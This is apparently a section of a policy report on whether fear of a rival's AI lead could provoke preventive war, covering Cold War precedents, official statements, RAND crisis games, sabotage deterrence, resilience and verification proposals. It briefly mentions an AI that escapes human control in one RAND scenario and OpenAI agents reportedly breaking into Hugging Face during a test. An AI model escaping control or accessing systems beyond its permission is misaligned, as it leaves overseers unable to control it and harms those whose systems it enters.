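In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said within days that the United States was trying to disarm his country, although none of the proposed weapons existed and many physicists doubted they could work.

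The Soviet Union responded to SDI by trying to get a treaty limiting it, working on missile defences of its own, and studying ways to defeat the American system. A group of Soviet scientists concluded that countermeasures such as decoys would cost a small fraction of what the United States would have to spend on the defence.

At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the finished system. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. This was a commitment problem. Reagan may well have meant his offer, but he could not bind a future president who had the weapon. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles even though it did not limit SDI, and the United States never deployed the system.

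This fits the theory, since missile defence would have taken decades to build, the Soviet Union had cheap ways to counter it, and war would have been catastrophic. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Soviet leaders never seriously considered attacking. The episode is therefore better evidence of what governments can do about a feared weapon than of what would make them start a war.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

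Soviet fears of a surprise attack were older than SDI. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence operation to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike. Its name, RYAN, was an abbreviation of the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the threat. They sent alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated their reports as evidence.

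The KGB also tried to calculate how far the Soviet Union was falling behind. According to a secret review for the American president in 1990, it had a computer program that weighed about 40,000 pieces of information and gave the United States a score of 100. Soviet officials considered 60 safe for their own country and 40 dangerously weak. In 1984 the Soviet score was about 45. A program like this can make a vague fear look like a measurement, even if officers feed it unreliable reports.

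From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the first American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet officials thought these missiles could hit Moscow within minutes, although the United States said their range was too short. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American officers in Europe noticed unusual activity but did not raise their own alert level.

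Specialists still disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". But an American intelligence estimate in May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. In 2020, the historian Simon Miles used archives from former Soviet allies to argue that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still being set up at the time.

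The alert seems to have been real, but no published Soviet document shows the leadership discussing a nuclear launch. On the available evidence, the exercise is a better example of dangerous preparation than of a war that nearly happened, though many Soviet records remain closed and new evidence could change that conclusion.

RYAN also concerned a pre-emptive attack more than a preventive one. Soviet leaders wanted warning of an American strike so that they could respond in time, and they would have wanted that even without fearing a future breakthrough. Mueller's example of Japan in 1941 is closer to a preventive war. An American oil embargo had left Japan with less than two years' supply, so its leaders could see their power declining, and they launched a disastrous war. Unlike the Soviet leaders, they did not face nuclear retaliation. Together the two cases are consistent with the theory,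 but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### Which capability would be easiest to overestimate?

A rival is most likely to overestimate a capability if it can see signs of a programme but cannot check the results.

| Capability | What a rival can see | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in space | Launches and satellites | How well the interceptors work |
| Drone swarms | Factories, exercises and use in war | How good the newest software is |
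| Finding submarines | Some of the satellites and underwater drones | Whether software can combine their readings |
| Influence operations | Some of the posts and accounts | Whether anyone changes their mind |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command and control | Very little | Whether the attacker has access and could use it |
| AI research | Data centres, chip purchases and public tests | Unreleased models and secret discoveries |

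Missile defence frightened Soviet leaders, but they had years to watch the programme and work out a response. Influence operations may be just as easy to overestimate, but they work so slowly that a fearful government has little reason to think it must strike by a particular date.

A secret cyberattack on nuclear command and control is probably the hardest capability to rule out. A government that searches its systems and finds nothing may have no intruder, or a very good one. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that its systems are compromised, and its searches would catch a skilled intruder only one time in five. A search that finds nothing would lower its estimate only to about 17 per cent.

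AI research is easier to see from outside but hard to interpret. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre with very little outward sign. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies profit from publicising them. But they point out that civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so a state could hide a military project behind a commercial one.

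A rival's silence can be a sign that it is close to a breakthrough. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But an AI company may stop publishing simply to protect its profits. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough. It also thinks the rival would stop publishing 90 per cent of the time if it were close and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. If the rival then stops publishing, the government should raise its estimate to 20 per cent. That is above the one-in-six threshold in the worked example, although four out of five such alarms would be false.

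Cyber capabilities are the hardest to see, and they are also difficult to destroy because software is easy to copy. A government that feared a cyberattack on its missiles would therefore be more likely to change how it controlled them than to try to destroy the software. It could isolate the missiles' computers from other networks, which would threaten nobody. It could also prepare to launch faster or give more officers the power to fire, which would make an accidental war more likely. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, but still thinks advances in targeting or missile defence might push states into dangerous changes of this kind.

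## How do governments now judge a rival's AI lead?

In their official documents, the American, Chinese and Russian governments mostly treat AI as a source of wealth, ordinary military strength and influence. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons, and claims that it could bring down a government, come mainly from speeches, retired officials and newspaper paraphrases.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Those benefits would be large, but far short of a single decisive weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that China wanted to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news,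 imitate people online and help attack computer networks. These uses don't require AI much better than what existed at the time.

American policy on cyberattacks has become more openly aggressive. In *When AI runs the operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee quote President Trump's cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, which promises to adopt AI agents that can "securely scale network defense and disruption". They read this as a shift from using AI as a security tool to using autonomous agents for attack as well as defence, and a Chinese planner could reasonably do the same.

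The phrase "wonder weapon" has never been official policy language. Mitre, an outside expert, used it in Senate testimony, saying only that AGI "might" produce one (The Washington Times, 2025).

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

The most alarming comparison by a serving official came from the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 30 June 2026. He recalled talking to many of the president's security and economic advisers about the most advanced AI models, and said it would "not be misplaced" to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". These quotations come from his prepared text, which the CIA later published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). The Record reported nearly identical words from the speech itself.

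Ratcliffe was talking about advanced models in general. He did not claim that China had such a weapon or explain which capabilities he meant. Insurance Journal (2026) made the remark seem more specific by joining it to another line, about "rewriting the reality of conflict", as if that line described the digital nuclear weapons. In the prepared text, the line comes much earlier and refers to AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together. Ratcliffe's example was the cheap drones that kill Russian recruits in Ukraine.

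He also described changes inside the CIA, including to how it buys technology. Acquiring a new system used to take as long as 24 months, and a security assessment took at least nine more. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He predicted that the country that makes the best use of technology will determine the world's future, which in Mitre's terms is a systemic shift.

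One passage does come close to the idea of a disabling cyberattack. Ratcliffe warned that a country could have the world's greatest conventional military and still find its adversaries "in charge" if it could not protect its command-and-control systems. His view deserves some weight because he sees secret intelligence and was describing a discussion among senior advisers. But he was asking technology companies to work with his agency, which gave him a reason to make the stakes sound high.

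### The Five Eyes warning

Eight days earlier, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had jointly warned that advanced AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

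The agencies addressed the warning mainly to company boards and executives. Their advice was to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse the response to a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. They expected AI to improve defence over time. They did not name a hostile country or a particular AI model.

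Press coverage added a list of enemies and a prediction of catastrophe to the agencies' advice. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the advice to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might quickly catch up with American AI. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* repeated a paraphrase from The Guardian that models able to take down governments were only months away, though the agencies had written nothing about taking down governments. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) stayed closer to the original, describing technology that would greatly strengthen hackers.

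A claim about American tests of an Anthropic model also sounded worse than the tests seem to have been. Senator Mark Warner said he had learned from intelligence briefings that the model found weaknesses in classified systems within hours instead of weeks, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. The New York Times reported that these were controlled tests meant to find weaknesses, so nobody had really hacked a classified network. A foreign intelligence officer who saw only Warner's account might still conclude that the United States could do the same to his country's secret systems.

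### How American agencies treated the new models

A government's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs about a technology than its statements. Shortly before the Five Eyes statement, the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Decoder reports that it acted on the advice of national security authorities. Governments restrict weapons technology in this way, but the United States also restricts advanced computer chips, which have many civilian uses. The order shows that officials thought the models were too valuable or dangerous to share freely, but not that they expected the models to decide a war.

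Officials who work with these models have described them less dramatically than Ratcliffe did. Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it’s scary'* (2026) quotes Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, who called models like Mythos a "reflection point" for agencies that hold sensitive information. He was concerned about the security of those agencies' own networks.

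Cyber Command, which carries out the American military's cyber operations, wants to be able to switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that this could include an "open-source made-in-China model" if operators wanted one (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). He had a practical reason to avoid relying on one supplier, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and the White House was still negotiating access to Mythos. But he also seems to regard models as replaceable, which would be strange if the command thought one American model gave it a decisive advantage.

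### What former officials expect

Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, and they disagree. In February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like.

| Who | Former or current role | Main expectation or worry |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Panetta | Former defence secretary | An attack equivalent to several nuclear bombs that paralyses a country |
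| Michael Hayden | Former CIA director | An attack on a new scale is certain, possibly by Russia |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command | A non-state group loses control of its AI agents |
| Jen Easterly | Former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Familiar methods, with more automation |
| Chris Inglis | Former national cyber director | AI makes leaders too confident about attacking |
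| Michael Sulmeyer | Former assistant defence secretary | Attacks on hospitals |
| Kevin Mandia | Founder of the security company Mandiant | An attack on a few targets or one industry |

Only Panetta described something like a wonder weapon. Mandia doubted that anyone would attack everything at once, because using up the best tools on every target would make no sense. His argument is good for criminals and for states that expect a long contest, but weaker for a state that thinks it has one chance to disarm its rival.

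Inglis's worry may be the most relevant to a crisis. He feared that a machine's advice would lead a leader to see an opportunity that had to be seized, and so make an attack more likely. This could happen if the advice convinced the AI's own government that the AI could disarm an enemy, even if it couldn't.

In his later RAND paper, Sulmeyer lists two obstacles to strategic cyberattacks besides the shortage of experts. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, and complicated secrecy rules have hindered them. He expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If AI made up for the shortage of experts without making the effects more predictable, a state could attack many more targets but would still not know whether it had disarmed its rival.

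### What Beijing and Moscow have said

Chinese leaders acknowledge that their country is behind in some areas of AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to recognise the gap and redouble their efforts, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He called AI a strategic technology and emphasised self-reliance in chips and basic software. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both men were mainly describing an economic and technological problem, although China's leaders also see technology as a basis for military power.

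China's position on military AI comes closer to a fear of being dominated. In a paper submitted to a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021, it urged countries, especially major powers, not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage", warning that this could cause miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. "Absolute military advantage" is close in meaning to a decisive strategic advantage, but the appeal is also useful diplomacy for a country that is trying to slow down a stronger competitor while developing military AI itself.

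China and Russia have been much more specific about missile defence. In a joint statement on strategic stability on 8 May 2025, they called Trump's planned missile shield, now named Golden Dome, deeply destabilising. They also objected to American plans to destroy missiles before launch. The disarming strike that Pimpale describes combines these two capabilities, and both governments evidently take the combination seriously. However, their objections did not depend on the United States having better AI.

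In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's national time, and warned that damage there could disrupt communications, finance, electricity, transport and space launches. The United States similarly accuses China over the Volt Typhoon hacks. Each government therefore says it has found the other inside systems whose failure would cause widespread harm, and has reason to worry about that whether or not it believes in AGI.

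Beijing does not seem to have replied directly and publicly to either Ratcliffe's comparison or the Five Eyes statement. We can infer little from this, because a government that feared an American lead in hacking would have good reasons not to say so.

American analysts sometimes fill such gaps with their own interpretation. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a 2026 speech in which Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and concludes that China had declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. That conclusion is CSIS's inference, since a state can want to lead the writing of international rules without wanting to dominate a rival.

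Chinese military writers expect AI to transform war into what they call "intelligentised" warfare, but they are often less confident about their own forces. In a 2024 review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, CSET found that defence specialists worried about data, sensors and communications, and about whether commanders could trust AI systems. These are individual opinions, and most were written before the current generation of models. Still, the specialists seem more concerned with the difficulties of adopting AI than expectant of a sudden, decisive breakthrough.

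Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has made the clearest official statement about AI and control of opinion. In 2017 he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At a Moscow conference in November 2025, he argued that language models are becoming one of the main ways of spreading information and can therefore shape the values and outlook of whole nations. He said Russia could not allow itself to depend on foreign models because its sovereignty was at stake.

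The influence Putin worried about would not have to be covert, unlike the operations researchers usually study. If millions of Russians asked a foreign company's chatbot about history and politics every day, the company could influence them without fake accounts. His remedy was to build Russian models and have Russians use them. His government, which already controls most of the country's media, also has a domestic reason to want this, so the speech is evidence of wanting control at home as well as fearing a rival.

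### RAND's crisis exercises

Public statements rarely show how officials would reason if they thought a rival was about to pull ahead. RAND has tried to find out through a series of games called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the project, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. They usually act as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a RAND facilitator as the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. RAND analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario.

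RAND ran the game *Two Moonshots* six times and published the results in October 2025. In the first turn, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage. To speed up American companies, the players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations. They also discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

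The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

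This is the clearest evidence that belief in a decisive advantage can change the advice a president receives, but it does not prove that the belief caused the difference. People who are already suspicious of China may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favor an aggressive policy. To isolate the effect of the belief, RAND would have to randomly assign participants to receive different intelligence about whether AGI would bring a lasting lead, then compare their recommendations.

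The second turn also reverses the usual American fear, because an American company now claims to have AGI. China would then have the stronger reason to consider a preventive attack. Nobody plays China, so the players can discuss how Beijing might respond but never face an opponent who surprises them.

In *Cyber Surprise*, another scenario that RAND ran six times, China suddenly gains a lead in using AI for cyber operations. This scenario is closer to Mitre's splendid first cyber strike, because the rival already has a dangerous capability. RAND also tells the players about the lead, which a real government might never be able to confirm.

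In *Robot Insurgency*, players don't have that information when they face a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that players would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI had escaped human control, they would need China's help to contain it, and they thought it would be very difficult to do both. A mistaken belief about China's AI could therefore lead them into conflict with the country whose help they needed.

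RAND's records for the four runs of *Robot Insurgency* show that current or former senior government leaders filled seven of the 50 places, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One run had no senior leaders and one member of government staff, while everyone in another was a current or former official. RAND chose participants partly because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may take claims about AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

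The number of runs is also small. Even if 39 per cent of such groups would recommend sabotaging a Chinese project, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of six groups did so. RAND plans to run a scenario many more times before judging which policies are best. No number of runs can show how likely a Chinese breakthrough is, because the scenario's design determines whether one happens.

Other American exercises have started from a similar assumption. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a game set in 2027 for members of two US House committees. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent gave the players an active opponent, but because it learned from past operations, it may be a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would use a capability they have never had.

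The US Army held an exercise, also set in 2027, with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario involved repeated AI cyberattacks on American military networks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's main cyber adviser, asked whether the Army should accept less human involvement in its defences during a war than in peacetime. Fear of a rival's AI can therefore encourage a military to put its own systems under less human control, even when it only wants to defend itself.

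### Fear or ordinary competition?

Most of the public record since 2025 is consistent with ordinary competition. Governments are trying to buy software faster, build their own models, protect their networks and keep useful technology away from rivals. They would do all of this even if they expected AI to be no more decisive than aircraft or computers.

Governments show the most fear of a decisive weapon where AI adds to a danger they already worried about. China and Russia worry about losing their ability to retaliate, and they cite a specific missile defence programme. American officials worry about hackers in their power and water systems, a danger that new models have made more urgent. Ratcliffe's remark suggests that some people near the president think AI could be decisive in itself, but he gave no sign that the United States planned to act against a rival's project for that reason.

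The public record is a poor guide to what leaders fear in private. Operation RYAN was secret, and Western governments learned about it largely through Gordievsky. A similar operation to watch American or Chinese data centres could exist today without being mentioned in any speech or white paper.

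## What has been proposed to keep these fears from causing war?

A government that attacks a rival to stop its AI project probably believes that the project will succeed, that success would leave its own country helpless, and that an attack would work. Most proposals for avoiding war try to weaken at least one of these beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to expect sabotage if it tries to dominate the others. Researchers at RAND would rather make countries resilient enough to live with coming second. Other proposals would give governments better information about each other, and some people think it is safest for their own side to win.

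### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival might lose control of a superintelligence and endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. A government that expects others to wreck its project has little reason to start it. The advice is about keeping this standoff from turning into a war.

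They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A state would start with espionage, for example by reading developers' messages. It could then turn to covert sabotage, by getting an insider to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. The results of training are hard to predict even without interference, so the developer might not realise anything was wrong. The next step is an open cyberattack that deletes code or shuts down a data centre's cooling or power. The last two steps are missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

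MAIM works only if states can detect dangerous projects early, can disable them, and will limit their retaliation when their own projects are sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would expose dangerous projects and help states avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer chatbots. To keep sabotage easy, they want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. To limit retaliation, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear in advance and put large data centres far from cities.

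Michael Mazarr of RAND disputes most of this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Suppose a project could finish its work with any five of its 20 data centres, and each attack had an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling one. The attacker would need to disable at least 16 and would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so. If the project needed only one surviving data centre, the attacker's chance would be about 1 per cent. Corrupted code that the developer copied to every site would spare the attacker from having to disable each one separately, but the developer might find and remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, from which Iran recovered within months.

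Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM requires both sides to be always ready to strike first, over something neither can measure well. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also be able to block their sabotage, so the leading state has a reason to hurry and its rivals have a reason to attack early.

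The original paper answers some of these objections. Its proposal relies mainly on cyberattacks, which do not require hundreds of missiles, and it claims that one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. It also singles out projects in which AI systems take over all the work of improving AI as especially dangerous. However, companies can automate research gradually, so a rival would still have to decide how much automation was too much.

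The proponents' best reply is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorses the idea, so discussing the limits openly is safer. They also see the standoff as temporary, giving states a reason to develop inspections that could replace it. This is a good argument for agreeing on limits if governments already think this way, but Mazarr sees little sign that they do. In his view, American officials expect to stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

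### Three ways to discourage an attack

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller instead considers how a country can discourage others from attacking its projects. He groups the options into protection, threatened punishment and reassurance.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country can hide or harden its facilities, intercept attackers, or spread its work over many sites. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Protection is also a poor deterrent when attacks are cheap. If a hacking attempt costs $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a delay worth $100 million to the attacker, it is still worth trying. Mueller counts strikes on the rival's offensive capabilities as a form of protection, but warns that they could start a major war.

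Another way to deter an attack is to threaten a punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's AI projects might not be enough, because a country that is losing the AI race may gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy a stronger one. American and Chinese nuclear forces probably discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. They are much less useful against small acts of sabotage, which nobody would expect to lead to nuclear war and which the victim may be unable to trace.

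Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI facilities away from civilians to limit the damage from an attack. However, more states may be willing to attack a remote data centre because doing so is less risky. A country could instead make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting facilities near civilians, where an attack would be more likely to provoke a severe response. This would discourage attacks, but a limited attack could then turn into a war.

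Reassurance makes peace more attractive. The leading country might share technology, let outsiders see what it is doing, or deliberately leave its AI industry open to attack. Mueller doubts that the United States could soon reassure China this way, because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Either side could also break its promises later, so he prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. These would not fully solve the commitment problem, since a state that gained a decisive advantage might no longer need the benefits.

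These approaches can undermine each other. A country cannot protect its data centres well and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, and technology it shares to build trust may help the other side attack. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and better ways to trace attackers, since neither threatens anyone. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces.

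### Making second place bearable

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply some of this to the United States. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI develops, and its leaders to have as many options as possible.

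The earlier example of preventive war shows how much countermeasures could matter. The declining state had a reason to attack if its rival's breakthrough was more than about 17 per cent likely, because the breakthrough would leave it with only a 10 per cent chance of winning a later war. If countermeasures kept that chance at 40 per cent, the state would have a reason to attack only if the breakthrough was more than 67 per cent likely. If they kept it at 45 per cent, the state would have no reason to attack even if the breakthrough were certain.

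American countermeasures would mainly reduce American fears, and a war could just as easily begin because China was afraid. China would need countermeasures of its own, and some American countermeasures might make China more afraid, as missile defence already does. It is also hard to prepare for a weapon that nobody has invented yet. A country can keep spare equipment and practise working without computers, but it may have to see a new weapon before it can design a specific counter.

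Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for the promises to work on their own.

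His strategy suits the future he expects, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance. If AI research suddenly accelerated, countries would have much less time to adapt, but the preparations would still be useful. In a July 2026 paper, Brian Jackson of RAND also treats resilience as a source of national advantage, arguing that how a society uses AI may matter more than how it develops the technology.

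### When would both countries hold back?

Resilience could also make it easier for two countries to slow down together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race in which each country chooses either a careful pace or a fast one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gains A and the loser gains a smaller amount, B. If the winner went fast, both countries lose an amount, c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or conflict. To keep the calculation simple, the model subtracts c from both countries' gains whenever either goes fast, even if the careful country wins.

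If x is the chance that a careful country beats a fast one, a country gains by racing against a careful rival when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The two countries' choices depend on the size of the shared cost. In each pair below, the first number is the payoff of the country named on the left.

| | Other country careful | Other country fast |
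|---|---|---|
| Careful, cost of 10 | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Fast, cost of 10 | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |
| Careful, cost of 30 | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Fast, cost of 30 | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. When the cost is 30, a country should be careful if it expects its rival to be careful. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because it would get 30 instead of 14. So even if both governments are convinced that AGI is dangerous, they may still race unless each can check that the other is being careful.

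Resilience makes defeat less damaging. If it raised the loser's payoff from 20 to 60, the left side of the inequality would fall from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 would then be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if the careful pace brings better returns before then, and harder if AGI may arrive soon. Suppose the original payoffs apply, the cost is 10, and both countries commit to one pace throughout. For restraint to be worthwhile, a careful country's payoff per round must be about 0.7 higher than it would be from racing if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 higher if the chance is 50 per cent. An agreement may therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still seems far away, which is when governments feel least need for one.

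The model assumes that both countries agree about the risks and rewards. It helps explain why they might race, but it cannot show when one would turn to sabotage or war because it includes no option for them to attack each other.

### Checking what a rival is building

Checking another country's AI is much harder than checking its nuclear power stations. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread across the whole economy. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks and aircraft, but one who examined a general-purpose AI model's code and training data might learn both military and commercial secrets.

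Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. An AI system would examine a facility's code and commands on site, then report only whether the facility was developing a dangerous new model. This would protect secrets, but both countries would have to trust the inspector and believe they had found every facility.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian machines, rather than trying to control AI in general. Armed forces could run their AI on special hardware and separate networks, or add a digital watermark that inspectors could recognise. States have created such differences before, often for other reasons. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in underground silos to protect them but still launched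 space rockets from above ground, which made the two much easier to tell apart.

A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on the standards. Vaynman and Volpe do not think the United States could impose them alone, or that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be enough, because too many others are developing AI. They expect companies to join to win profitable government business, keep access to important markets, and get help paying for compliance.

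The main weakness is that a watermark identifies only the weapons a state is willing to declare, so a drone without one could still be a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, and point out that Iran had more trouble hiding nuclear work because it had already accepted international safeguards. But a new version of a drone's software is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

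Their proposal also assumes that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that others will notice most breakthroughs. It therefore suits an arms race between rough equals better than a large, secret lead, the situation most likely to make a rival consider attacking.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have started with a much less ambitious step. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November.

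The two governments described the agreement differently. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not show that the talks are about systems far more capable than people. Both governments promise an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on AI.

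By 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that the countries were establishing the channel. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes him as saying that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year.

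Such a channel would be most useful after an accident. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning might stop American officials from treating it as an attack. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so the warning would need evidence, such as records of what the agents had done.

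A crisis hotline also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way if either government thought silence would strengthen its position. Even a reliable one would do little to reassure a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, because that fear does not depend on an accident.

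### The case for racing

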